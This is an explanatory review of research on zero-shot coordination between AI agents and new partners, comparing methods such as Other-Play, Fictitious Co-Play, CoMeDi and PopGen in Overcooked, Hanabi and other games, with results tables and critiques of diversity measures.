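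In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) began by playing with the agents that the 2019 team had released, including the human-trained one. Even in Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen, an agent could fail when a person left plates on several counters. Some agents stood still in a corner, and others kept putting down an onion and picking it up again. The agents had the skills to make another soup, but they had probably seen few kitchens in that condition.

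### The Button Game

Gessler and colleagues designed a small game to show that agents can fail with new partners even when they have no convention to agree on. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of N buttons. Bob sees one of 2N bulbs light up and has to guess the animal. If we number the buttons from 0 and write the cat as 0 and the dog as 1, then button a lights this bulb:

bulb = 2a + animal

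Button 3, for example, lights bulb 6 for a cat and bulb 7 for a dog. Even bulbs always mean a cat and odd bulbs a dog, so Bob can guess correctly without knowing Alice's habits. The team gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one.

The researchers trained ten pairs of agents by self-play. Each pair did well together, but the agents failed when they swapped partners. If an Alice always presses button 3, her Bob learns only about bulbs 6 and 7. With another Alice that presses button 5, he has no relevant experience, and random guessing earns zero on average. Another Bob, trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random, got a perfect score with every partner.

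A small change to the rules turns this into a problem of conventions. Suppose there are only two buttons, and the bulb shows which one Alice pressed but nothing about the animal. One pair may settle on the first button for a cat, while another settles on the first button for a dog. Bob has seen the bulb in both states many times, but he guesses wrong every time if his new Alice uses the opposite convention, and more practice in those states cannot help him.

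### Self-play from states that other pairs reach

To find out which problem dominates in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues gave agents experience of unfamiliar states without letting them train with unfamiliar partners. They trained ten agents as follows:

1. Pair the current agents with one another, play several episodes with each pairing, and save every tenth state.
2. Train each agent by self-play, starting each episode from a state drawn at random from the saved collection.
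3. Discard the collection and repeat, for ten rounds in all.

An agent might therefore begin an episode with onions scattered across the counters by a pair it wasn't part of, and have to continue from there with a copy of itself. The researchers compared these agents with ten trained by ordinary self-play for the same total number of steps.

| Layout | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Ordinary: gap | Added states: self-play | Added states: cross-play | Added states: gap |
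|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

The added states more than doubled cross-play returns in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit and nearly closed the gap in Forced Coordination. Some pairings in these three kitchens had delivered almost nothing under ordinary self-play, but every pairing could make and deliver soup once the states were added.

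Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the difficulty in Overcooked comes from unfamiliar states, which makes it a poor test of coordination. That conclusion is slightly overstated for Coordination Ring, where 60% of the original gap, or 71 points, remained. But this gap is hard to interpret because self-play returns also rose. About half of the agents with added states found a faster way to cook and scored around 300 in self-play, while the others stayed near the old level. Some of the remaining gap may therefore come from pairing fast cooks with slower ones.

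Besides filling gaps in the agents' experience, the added states may have given them shared habits. All ten agents drew from the same collection of saved states, and a saved state can reflect how the cooks who produced it behave. If most of the saved states show two cooks halfway round a clockwise lap, every agent may become slightly more likely to go clockwise. So although Gessler and colleagues never trained two different agents together, the agents were not fully independent.

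The original gap also varies between laboratories. Kang and colleagues ran plain self-play in the same kitchens and found a much larger gap in Coordination Ring, with scores of 287 in self-play and 41 in cross-play. In Cramped Room, where Gessler and colleagues had found almost no gap, the scores were 253 and 187. The share of failures that unfamiliar states explain may therefore depend on the training settings.

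These results support the rival explanation that Carroll and colleagues left untested, but only indirectly. Gessler and colleagues paired agents only with other agents, not with people. They showed that self-play agents gain a great deal from varied states, but not that this is why the cloned partner helped in 2019.

### Other-Play and the conventions of Hanabi

Hu and colleagues designed Other-Play to prevent Hanabi partners from interpreting the same hint differently. It is a form of self-play that uses the game's symmetries to stop agents from relying on arbitrary labels. Symmetries are ways of relabelling states and actions that leave the rules and rewards unchanged, such as swapping red and blue throughout a game of Hanabi.

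Ordinary self-play maximises the return J(π₁, π₂) of two policies trained together. Other-Play instead maximises

J_OP = average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where φ is a relabelling drawn at random from the known symmetries, and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after the relabelling. The agent has to do well with a partner who plays in the same way but may have settled each arbitrary choice differently.

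Forkel and colleagues give a small example. Two players each choose one of three actions and receive the same payoff:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| B | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Self-play leads both players to choose A or both to choose B, for a payoff of 2. But A and B are interchangeable, so half of the relabellings turn a partner who plays A into one who plays B. Under Other-Play, always choosing A therefore earns 2 half the time and −2 the other half, an average of zero. Always choosing C earns 1 under any relabelling, so Other-Play picks C.

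In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues shuffled the names of the five colours separately for each player at the start of every training game, so a card that one player saw as red might look green to the other. A rule such as "a red hint means discard your first card" then fails most of the time, so training discourages it.

The researchers trained agents with two self-play methods, each with and without Other-Play. One was an existing method, and the other added a task in which the agent learned to predict whether each card in its hand was playable, discardable or neither. They trained twelve agents for each of the four combinations, using four network designs and three random seeds.

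| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-Play raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 with almost no loss in self-play. The prediction task raised it further without using any symmetries. Hu and colleagues suggest that the task encourages agents to act on the literal information in a hint about the cards. Conventions therefore explain much of the gap, but agents can avoid the arbitrary ones in more than one way.

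Other-Play's shuffling of colours stops an agent from giving each colour its own secret meaning, but it doesn't stop the agent from using every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". One agent trained with Other-Play did this and was the worst partner in its group. Agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly with each other, while agents with larger networks developed more varied strategies and cooperated less well.

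The Other-Play agent also did better than the self-play agent with the board game club. Each of the 20 members played one game with each agent. Teams lost all their lives in 85% of games with the self-play agent, against 45% with the Other-Play agent. In comparisons between games that used the same deck, the Other-Play agent scored higher in 15 of 20 cases and tied in two (p = .004). The Other-Play agent had also trained with the card prediction task, so shuffling the colours may not explain all of the difference.

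Other-Play works less well with more players. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, Other-Play agents scored 23.98 in self-play but 17.36 in cross-play, and 12.18 in teams that included a bot trained on human games. Designers also have to know a game's symmetries in advance. Even then, as Forkel and colleagues point out, a game can have several best Other-Play policies that do not work together.

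Hu and colleagues also trained a population of agents in Hanabi, but this did not produce high cross-play scores. In hindsight they were not surprised, because the same approach fails in the lever game.

### Unfamiliar states in Hanabi

Unfamiliar states also cause some failures in Hanabi. To measure these failures, researchers first need agents that rarely disagree about conventions. Off-belief learning produces such agents by training them to interpret past moves as if a fixed policy had chosen those moves. At the first level of training, that policy is random, so agents take hints literally. Each later level builds on the conventions of the one below.

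Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Team Learning*, changed which states these agents trained in. While collecting training games, they let a different policy take the partner's turns but kept the rule for interpreting moves the same. The agent therefore saw the states that another partner leads to without learning that partner's conventions. At the fifth level of training, this raised the cross-play score from 23.99 to 24.24 and reduced the gap between self-play and cross-play from 1.28% to 0.12% of the self-play score.

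The gain was small because little room for improvement remained. There was much more room with a bot that imitates human play. Cui and colleagues gave their agents 3,200 recorded games by this bot, and the average score with it rose from 16.19 to 16.64. With another test agent, Rank Bot, the average rose from 14.47 to 15.66. Neither increase is large compared with its margin of error. Games lost because of the trained agent's own mistakes fell more clearly, by 29% with the human-like bot and 25% with Rank Bot.

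Practice in a new partner's states prevented some serious errors, but scores with the human-like bot remained far below 24. The bot's own mistakes probably explain part of the shortfall. The bot may also follow human conventions that the agent's fixed way of interpreting moves doesn't allow for.

### OvercookedV2

Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2, a new version of the game, so that training on varied states would not be enough for agents to work with unfamiliar partners. Each cook starts in a random position and sees only two squares in every direction. An order can call for either of two ingredients, and cooks can see the display showing the current order only from nearby. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20, so a cook who guesses the order averages zero.

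The cook who can see the order has to let the other know what it is. The researchers built two kitchens for each of three versions of this problem:

- **Grounded Coordination.** The cook who sees the order can press a button that shows it to the other cook, at a small cost in points. Agents trained by self-play can avoid the cost by inventing a code.
- **Test-Time Protocol Formation.** The kitchen has no such button, but both cooks find out whether each delivery was correct. With a new partner, they have to work out a code during the game.
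- **Demo Cook.** The cooks get neither a button nor feedback. One cook can show what the order is by putting the right ingredient in the pot.

The table gives the self-play return followed by the cross-play return.

| Layout | Ordinary self-play | Self-play with added states | Other-Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 | 121 / −9 |
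| Test-Time Protocol, simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 | 175 / −11 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 195 / 40 | 192 / 60 | 162 / 62 |

In the simple Grounded Coordination kitchen, agents with added states earned 156 points with their training partners but −17 with others, which is no better than guessing. Recordings show that a self-play agent may place an ingredient on the middle counter as a signal, and an unfamiliar partner then either stalls or keeps delivering the wrong dish. Cross-play returns in this kitchen also varied widely between pairings, with a standard deviation of 115 points, as one would expect if some pairs happen to share a code while others use opposite codes.

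Added states helped most in the simple Demo Cook kitchen, where they raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112. Even without an agreed code, the other cook can infer something about the order from an onion in the pot, so an agent that can handle the situation has a good chance of responding correctly.

Other-Play shuffled the two ingredients as it had shuffled colours in Hanabi. Its cross-play returns were close to zero in the Grounded Coordination and Test-Time Protocol kitchens, which suggests that it removed some harmful codes without replacing them with anything useful. In the Test-Time Protocol kitchens, no fixed code can work with every partner, so the agent has to adapt as it plays. Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent with a population of self-play partners, never averaged more than 46 in cross-play. Good cross-play is possible in these kitchens, however. In *Coding Agents Are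 Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) reached returns of 120 to 218 across all six kitchens with policies that language models wrote as code.

### Telling the two causes apart

Before looking for either cause, a tester should check that the agents can play the game. Wolski and colleagues trained 22 implementations of Other-Play in Yokai and discarded 11 because their self-play scores were too low. In one of the 11 they kept, three of the eight agents were noticeably weaker than the rest. If every agent plays every other, three weak agents take part in 18 of the 28 pairings, so their weak play can make it look as if the method produces agents with clashing conventions.

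Once the agents are known to be competent, the experiments above suggest several ways to diagnose a failure.

| Check | If the state is unfamiliar | If conventions clash |
|---|---|---|
| Restart from the point of failure, with a copy of the agent as its partner | The pair stays stuck | The pair recovers |
| Compare how the two agents respond to the same signal in their own self-play games | They respond alike | They respond differently |
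| Retrain by self-play from states reached in cross-play | Cross-play improves | Cross-play changes little |
| Retrain with shuffled labels | Cross-play changes little | Cross-play improves, if the convention depended on those labels |

The first check is the quickest because it needs no retraining. Suppose an agent is waiting at the top pot while a person fills the bottom one. A tester can save the state of the kitchen and replace the person with a copy of the agent. If the two copies start cooking again, the agent can handle the state, and the problem was its prediction of what the person would do. If they both stand still, the agent cannot continue from that state. If the agent has memory, the tester should run the check once with the memory intact and once with it cleared, since the agent may still be acting on a signal it misread earlier.

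Hu and colleagues used a version of the second check. For each Hanabi agent, they counted how often it answered each of its partner's moves with each reply. The counts came from self-play, where the agents were in familiar states, so differences between agents' counts pointed to different conventions. Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison in Overcooked's Counter Circuit. They put self-play agents in the same state, holding an onion below a pot, and found that the agents favoured different actions. The original kitchens therefore do produce distinct conventions, although agents that favour different actions can still work well together.

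A clash of conventions often leads agents into unfamiliar states. In Coordination Ring, two cooks who circle in opposite directions soon meet face to face in a corridor, a situation a self-play agent may never have encountered. If five of Gessler and colleagues' ten ordinary agents had circled clockwise and five counterclockwise, 20 of the 45 possible pairings would have agreed on a direction. If those pairs had scored the usual 214 and the others nothing, the average would have been 95, close to the measured 96. This may be a coincidence, since many of the failing pairs did deliver a few soups. After training with added states, no pairing failed completely. Either the agents had learned to get past each other, or the shared states had led more of them to circle the same way. Researchers could tell which by recording each agent's direction before and after the change.

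## Experiments that vary the training partners

Most researchers add unfamiliar partners to training, rather than only unfamiliar states as Gessler and colleagues did. They usually do this in two stages. They first build a population of partner policies and freeze it, so that the partners no longer learn. They then train a cooperator, often one with memory, alongside partners drawn from that population.

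### Partners of different skill

Fictitious Co-Play uses ordinary self-play to produce varied partners. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 agents that differed only in their random seeds. They saved three versions of each: one before any training, one when the agent had reached half its final reward, and one at the end. They then trained the cooperator with all 96 versions. The different seeds are meant to supply different conventions, while the earlier versions, which require no extra training time, stand in for less skilled players.

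To find out which kind of variety mattered, the team removed the earlier versions, gave the partners different network designs, or did both. The table shows the average number of soups delivered in 540 steps across the five standard Overcooked kitchens.

| Test partner | Full method | No earlier versions | Varied networks added | Varied networks, no earlier versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
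| Held-out self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Without the earlier versions of its training partners, the cooperator still trained with 32 separate agents, but deliveries with the human proxy fell by more than half. Removing those versions also shrank the population from 96 partners to 32, so a fairer comparison would have replaced them with 64 additional fully trained agents. Varying the partners' networks helped only when the earlier versions were missing.

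The gain with untrained agents is unsurprising, because the full method trained with partners like them. The gain with the human proxy is more informative. A half-trained partner leaves things in odd places and stands in the way, which takes the cooperator into states that two experts rarely reach. The earlier versions may therefore help by exposing the cooperator to more states, as Gessler and colleagues' added states do, rather than by resembling human beginners.

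*ConventionPlay* (2026) also varies ability, but by giving partners hidden limits on what they can do. The cooperator therefore has to explore which ways of coordinating each partner supports.

### Rewarding partners for acting differently

Different random seeds do not guarantee different strategies. In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) trained self-play agents in a game where two players score by meeting at one of four landmarks. The agents in each group of four preferred 2.8 different landmarks on average, and in one of the five groups every agent preferred the same one. If each agent had picked a landmark at random, the expected number would have been 4 × (1 − (3/4)⁴), or about 2.7. The agents' preferences were about as varied as random picks, but four random picks usually miss at least one landmark.

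Maximum Entropy Population training rewards variety directly. It trains K partners at the same time and gives them a bonus for the entropy, or unpredictability, of their average policy p̄. This entropy has two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/K) Σ H(pₖ) + JSD(p₁, …, p_K)

The sum measures how random the individual partners are. The other term, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much their policies differ, and is zero when the policies are all the same. Suppose that in some state one partner always goes left and another always goes right. Their average policy is an even split, which has one bit of entropy, all of it from the difference between them. If both partners instead choose by coin toss, their average policy also has one bit of entropy, but their policies are identical. The bonus can therefore produce erratic partners as well as different ones.

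The method also ranks the partners by the cooperator's recent return with them and draws the harder ones more often. With four partners and the setting that Teiletche and colleagues used, the hardest appears in 40% of games and the others in 30%, 20% and 10%. Like worst-case training, this can waste practice on partners that no cooperator could do well with.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* that training an agent on any fixed objective over a whole population of partners can leave it unable to work with some of them. Their method changes the objective each round by measuring how well the existing strategies cooperate, then training a new strategy with more weight on those that are hard to work with.

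### Partners that fail with each other

Two partners can act differently without requiring different responses. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, give the example of two pairs of cooks who divide the work in the same way but walk by different routes. Their actions look like two strategies, yet the pairs could swap members and still deliver as many soups. The researchers propose treating two conventions as different if the return falls when their players are mixed.

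Sarkar and colleagues compared two ways of finding diverse training partners in a game where two players each choose left or right several times without seeing each other's choices. Many joint strategies reach one payoff, S, and players using different S strategies can still coordinate. Only one strategy reaches a different payoff, G, and it fails with all the others. A method that rewarded differences in action probabilities usually found several versions of the S strategy. The other method trained a new pair to maximise its own return minus the return its members got when playing with members of the existing pair. If the existing pair uses an S strategy, another S strategy scores S − S = 0, while the G strategy scores its full payoff because it earns nothing with that pair. This method consistently found the G strategy.

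*Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (2022) reports a similar problem. In a game much like Rahman and colleagues' corner game, one existing method produced partners that differed only superficially. Agents earned more reward with unfamiliar partners when their training partners required different best responses.

Like Wang and colleagues' regret-maximising partners, partners rewarded for failing with each other tend to sabotage the game. In Overcooked, a cook might begin by putting a plate in an odd place. Its own training partner picks the plate up, but a stranger keeps fetching onions, so the cook can tell them apart and stops working with the stranger. Two policies may cook in exactly the same way after this opening signal, but their low return together makes them look like different strategies. In Hanabi, agents trained this way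 played cards that did not fit to end the game.

One remedy for Hanabi, called ADVERSITY, reinterprets what a player has seen so that a game with a stranger looks like a game with its usual partner. It relies on hidden cards, so it does not help in Overcooked, where both cooks can see the whole kitchen. Sarkar and colleagues' remedy, mixed-play, needs no hidden information:

1. Begin an episode by randomly mixing moves from self-play with moves from cross-play, and ignore any reward.
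2. At a random moment, without any signal to the players, let the new policy control both of them.
3. Reward the new policy for everything the pair earns from then on.

A failed handshake now tells the policy little. The player opposite may be about to become a copy of itself, in which case a sabotaged kitchen would cost it reward. The complete method, CoMeDi, adds partners one at a time. Each new policy p maximises

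J(p, p) − α J(p, q) + β M(p, q)

where J is the return of a pair, q is the existing partner that p works with best, and M is the mixed-play return.

The weight β has to be set carefully. Sarkar and colleagues tested it in a game where two players stand on a line of five spots, must move every turn, and score by landing on the same spot. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. Their first policy worked well with a scripted player that tended to go right, so a useful second policy would work well with one that tended to go left.

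| β | Return with itself (2 is perfect) | Return with left-leaning script | Cross-play games where a player steps off | Cross-play games that repeat the first convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | 1.13 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 1.27 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.38 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.90 | 1.23 | 0% | 24% |

The policy sometimes lost on purpose when trained without mixed-play, and it drifted back to the existing convention when mixed-play was weighted too heavily. The researchers could identify the best weight because they had already written the players the new policy was meant to suit, which is rarely possible in a larger game.

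People also don't necessarily use the incompatible conventions that a training method finds. CoMeDi found eight for Coordination Ring. When 25 people played with the resulting agent, a classifier linked about 47% of the situations that arose to a particular convention. Half of those situations matched the first convention, which came from ordinary self-play, and almost none matched three of the others.

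### Partners with different preferences

All these methods train partners to maximise the game's reward, but a person may care about something else. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, built an Overcooked kitchen called Distant Tomato, where a soup takes either three onions or three tomatoes. The tomatoes are further away, so every policy in their Fictitious Co-Play population learned to cook only onion soup. When a partner began a tomato soup, the agent trained with this population added onions and ruined it.

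Their method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, gives each training partner a different reward by assigning random weights to events in the game, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup. One partner might gain points for handling tomatoes and lose them for handling onions. Each biased partner trains alongside an agent that pursues the real reward. After training, the method keeps the biased partner for the population.

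Many of the random rewards lead to the same behaviour, so the researchers counted how often each partner caused each event and kept the 18 of 36 biased partners whose counts differed most. They then added 18 partners from Maximum Entropy Population training. The table shows average returns with several test partners. Trajectory Diversity, one of the methods they compared, rewards a population for producing different sequences of states and actions.

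| Test partner and kitchen | Fictitious Co-Play | Maximum entropy | Trajectory Diversity | Hidden-utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy, Coordination Ring | 161 | 162 | 151 | 160 |
| Human proxy, Counter Circuit | 96 | 109 | 60 | 107 |
| Script that leaves onions on the counters, Counter Circuit | 64 | 89 | 82 | 108 |
| Script that only puts tomatoes in pots, Distant Tomato | 16 | 20 | 23 | 278 |

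Training with hidden-utility partners made little difference when agents were tested with the human proxies, but a very large difference when they were tested with the scripted tomato cook. The proxies were based on play in kitchens that had only onions, and Yu and colleagues found that they reproduced only a narrow part of what people did even there. Scripted partners were better at exposing strategies the agents lacked. But they also favoured hidden-utility training, because they had strong preferences about particular objects, and the method creates partners that vary in this way.

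Yu and colleagues prove that some hidden reward can account for any fixed way of playing. This guarantee is weaker than it seems, because a hidden reward that is always zero makes every policy equally good for the partner and so accounts for any of them. The proof does not show that random weights on a short list of events will produce the habits that people have.

The same experiments show how much the training details matter. The best published return with the Counter Circuit proxy had been about 55. Yu and colleagues' own version of Fictitious Co-Play, with 36 partners and 100 million steps of training per policy, reached 96. Changing the training partners added at most another 13 points.

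### Sampling partners from a generative model

A model trained on the games of a fixed population of partners can produce new partners indefinitely. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder turns a recorded game into a short list of numbers, z, that summarises how a player behaves. The decoder predicts the player's next action from z and the game so far. Training improves these predictions while keeping the distribution of z close to a standard bell curve. The researchers can then draw a random z from that curve and let the decoder play as a new partner.

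GAMMA draws a new partner for each training episode. Some of these partners have styles that fall between those of the original players. In simulated tests with a human proxy, cooperators trained this way did better than those trained directly with the same Fictitious Co-Play, maximum entropy or CoMeDi populations. The advantage was largest in the kitchens with the most ways to cooperate.

Liang and colleagues can also steer the model towards human play using only 20 to 50 recorded games. They encode the recordings, average the values of z and draw training partners from near that average. They also adjust both networks to fit the recordings. When they encoded human and simulated games in the same space, the simulated populations covered only part of the region where the human games lay.

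A generative model cannot supply strategies that its source population lacks. Liang and colleagues created a kitchen where cooks could make onion or tomato soup, and adding the wrong ingredient could spoil the dish. The CoMeDi population never learned to use tomatoes, so neither did the GAMMA cooperator trained on its games. The researchers explain that combining an onion cook with a tomato cook can leave the kitchen in an unrecoverable state, which makes CoMeDi less likely to include both. Mixed-play, which CoMeDi uses to prevent sabotage, may be responsible, since it requires a new partner to do well in whatever state the mixed moves have produced. If so, mixed-play also excluded a strategy that people might reasonably choose.

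### Partners written by a language model

Teiletche and colleagues' method, PopGen, starts from descriptions of strategies. A language model is given information about the game and generates more strategies than it needs, each with an estimated probability, then merges them into a smaller set of good ones. One example is a cook who specialises in taking onions to the pot. To measure diversity, the researchers convert each description into a list of numbers representing its meaning and average the distances between these lists.

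The model next writes each strategy as a Python function that chooses the partner's actions. Another model reviews test games and judges whether the partner behaves as described. If it does not, an adviser model suggests changes and the code is rewritten, for up to five attempts in total. In the games used for these revisions, the partners' behaviour matched their descriptions 57% of the time on the first attempt and 80% on the best one. In games from new starting positions, it matched 66% of the time.

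Asking for unusual strategies can also produce silly ones. When the researchers requested each strategy separately, the strategies averaged 14.45 out of 15 for quality, which another model rated on realism, relevance and detail, but scored only 0.446 for diversity. PopGen's strategies scored 12.74 for quality and 0.728 for diversity.

The language model took about 8 seconds to write a partner as code, while training a partner on a reward that the model had written took 48 minutes. Partners written as code also followed their descriptions more closely, and cooperators trained with them earned more in all four games tested.

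### Measuring diversity

Each method can count as diverse a population that teaches the cooperator very little.

| Measure | Methods that use it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the average policy | Maximum entropy | Identical partners score well if they act randomly |
| Differences in actions or paths | Trajectory Diversity | Two routes to the same pot count as different strategies |
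| Low returns in cross-play | CoMeDi | Partners can score well by sabotaging the game |
| Differences in how often events occur | Hidden-utility | Partners who do the same things in a different order look alike |
| Distance between descriptions | PopGen | The code may not behave as described |

How researchers combine these differences also matters. Suppose two of four partners never serve soup and the other two do nothing else. The average difference between pairs in the share of time spent serving is 0.67. If the four instead spend 0, ⅓, ⅔ and all of their time serving, the average falls to 0.56, even though they now cover the range evenly. An average can therefore favour duplicates at the extremes. Yu and colleagues' filter and PopGen's diversity score both add up or average differences between pairs.

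Zhang and colleagues measured a population's diversity by the smallest gap between any two partners. On this measure, the population with duplicates scores zero and the evenly spaced one scores ⅓. They compared how partners acted in the same recorded states and found that their population was slightly more diverse than those from Fictitious Co-Play, maximum entropy and CoMeDi. However, a large and varied population would score low if it contained one pair of near-duplicates.

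### PopGen's tests of diversity and robustness

Teiletche and colleagues compared PopGen with older methods in four two-player games. In Rendezvous, the players meet at a landmark. In Foraging, they collect food that may take both of them to gather. In Predator–Prey, they can catch rabbits alone or larger prey together. In Overcooked, they share a single large room. For each game, the researchers wrote four test partners by hand and kept them hidden from the language models.

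Every population had four partners except Fictitious Co-Play's, which had twelve. Each cell shows the average return with the four test partners, followed by the worst-case return, averaged over five runs.

| Training partners | Rendezvous | Foraging | Predator–Prey | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopGen | 1.70 / 1.41 | 0.87 / 0.76 | 1.59 / 1.33 | 120.9 / 31.2 |
| CoMeDi | 1.56 / 1.40 | 0.59 / 0.49 | 1.02 / 0.64 | 86.3 / 11.2 |
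| Maximum entropy | 1.45 / 0.62 | 0.72 / 0.68 | 1.30 / 0.98 | 33.8 / 2.3 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.93 / 0.00 | 0.80 / 0.73 | 1.27 / 1.07 | 40.5 / 0.0 |
| Self-play agents | 1.01 / 0.00 | 0.81 / 0.71 | 1.21 / 1.04 | 63.4 / 0.0 |

PopGen had the highest average and worst-case returns in every game. However, its worst-case return in Overcooked varied widely across the five runs, with a mean of 31.2 and a standard deviation of 44.6. At least one run must therefore have scored about 11 or less, no better than CoMeDi's average of 11.2.

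Among the older methods, those that did more to promote diversity did not always perform better. CoMeDi nearly matched PopGen's worst-case return in Rendezvous, where players have to agree on an arbitrary landmark, but was the weakest method in Foraging and Predator–Prey. This may be partly because CoMeDi trains its cooperator differently, combining self-play with copying its partners' recorded moves.

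The Overcooked results show that specialist partners matter because a cooperator gains little from learning a job unless some of its training partners leave that job undone. Two of the test partners only collected and served soup, so the cooperator had to bring the onions. With these partners, PopGen's cooperator put about five onions in the pot per game, while cooperators trained with self-play agents or Fictitious Co-Play put in none. CoMeDi's cooperator put in ten or more and scored 141 and 112 with the two partners, while PopGen's scored 53 with each. But when the partner filled the pot and started the cooking but never served, PopGen's cooperator scored 341 and CoMeDi's scored 81.

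But the self-play agents in this test played badly, which makes the comparison less informative. Among the 20 that Teiletche and colleagues examined, serving soup made up 0% of completed tasks, after rounding. The game also rewarded steps such as filling a pot, so agents could earn points without delivering anything. The researchers attribute the result to the population settling on too few strategies. The agents may also have needed more training, since self-play agents in other laboratories deliver plenty of soup. A stronger baseline would be a population of agents that play well but all use similar strategies.

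### Larger populations

To test how robustness changes with population size, Teiletche and colleagues trained Overcooked cooperators with one, two, three, four, six or eight distinct PopGen partners. They repeated partners to fill each training pool to eight and kept the amount of training the same. They generated five populations of each size.

With one or two distinct training partners, the worst-case return was around zero in every run. It rose sharply with three, and its highest average was 39. The diversity score rose from 0 with one partner to 0.51 with four, then levelled off. Adding the fourth partner raised the average return by 34%, but further partners added little.

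This is the most direct simulated evidence that broader coverage makes an agent more robust. The number of partners and their diversity rose together, though, so it is hard to say how far the evidence extends. A clearer test would compare groups of four similar partners with groups of four dissimilar ones. The score may also have levelled off because the test partners needed help with only a few jobs. Once the training partners had left each of those jobs undone at least once, more variety could not improve the score much. The experiment could not show whether training with a ninth partner helped the agent work with people who change jobs halfway through.

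A larger training population can lower returns. When Yu and colleagues skipped their filter and kept all 36 biased partners, the population grew from 36 to 54, but returns with the human proxies fell clearly in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Duplicate partners make some strategies more common in training without adding new ones. Replacing the maximum entropy partners with additional biased partners also lowered returns in Counter Circuit, so some training with partners who pursue the real reward seems to help.

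Varied partners also make training less stable. Each partner pulls the cooperator's policy in a different direction, so the learning algorithm needs many games per update to find a change that helps overall. When Yu and colleagues ran only 50 or 100 games in parallel, training became unstable and broke down in three of their five kitchens. They used 300 for their main experiments.

### Partners with human limits

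Another way to make training partners more human is to limit how fast they react and how much they notice. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) used this approach in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The cooperator controlled the main engine, and its partner controlled the side thrusters.

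Forty-five partners were trained with limits taken from research on human perception and movement. Each partner took roughly 140 to 190 milliseconds to react to what it saw, then had to wait before starting another action. It had to hold a control for at least 80 milliseconds and could not notice small changes in speed or tilt. The exact limits varied between partners, but all the partners pursued the ordinary reward.

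The researchers compared these partners with 20 people who played alone, using 22 measures of how they flew. The overall difference from people was 4.12 for the limited partners and 7.41 for ordinary agents, compared with 1.19 between two random halves of the human group. The limited partners' presses on the side thrusters lasted about as long as people's, while ordinary agents' presses were much shorter.

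However, the limited partners did not vary as much as people. Average press times for the main engine had a standard deviation of 171 milliseconds among people but only 49 among the limited partners. People also spent more time touching neither control than the limited partners did, and the ordinary agents were closer to people on that measure. Varying reaction times alone does not seem to reproduce differences in people's habits or in how cautiously they fly.

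Simmons and colleagues then trained each cooperator with partners from one of four sources. They tested it with new partners, some from that source and some from the other three.

| Training partners | Return with new partners from the same source | Return with partners from the other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like limits | 203 | 267 |
| Population-based training | 278 | 243 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 280 | 233 |
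| Partner that learned alongside the cooperator | 243 | 223 |

Only the cooperators trained with limited partners earned higher returns when they were paired with partners from a different source, partly because limited partners were the hardest for all the cooperators to work with. With partners from sources that neither group had trained with, these cooperators did about as well as those from population-based training or Fictitious Co-Play. A planned trial with 100 people will test whether training with the more human-like partners better prepares cooperators to work with people.

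Testing only with new seeds can make an agent look more robust than it is, as the large drops in the other rows show. A Fictitious Co-Play cooperator earned 280 points with new-seed partners it had never met, but nearly 50 fewer with partners that had not been trained the same way. Human partners also differ from the new-seed partners in this respect, so a high score with new seeds alone is weak evidence that an agent will work well with people.

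### The cost of a population

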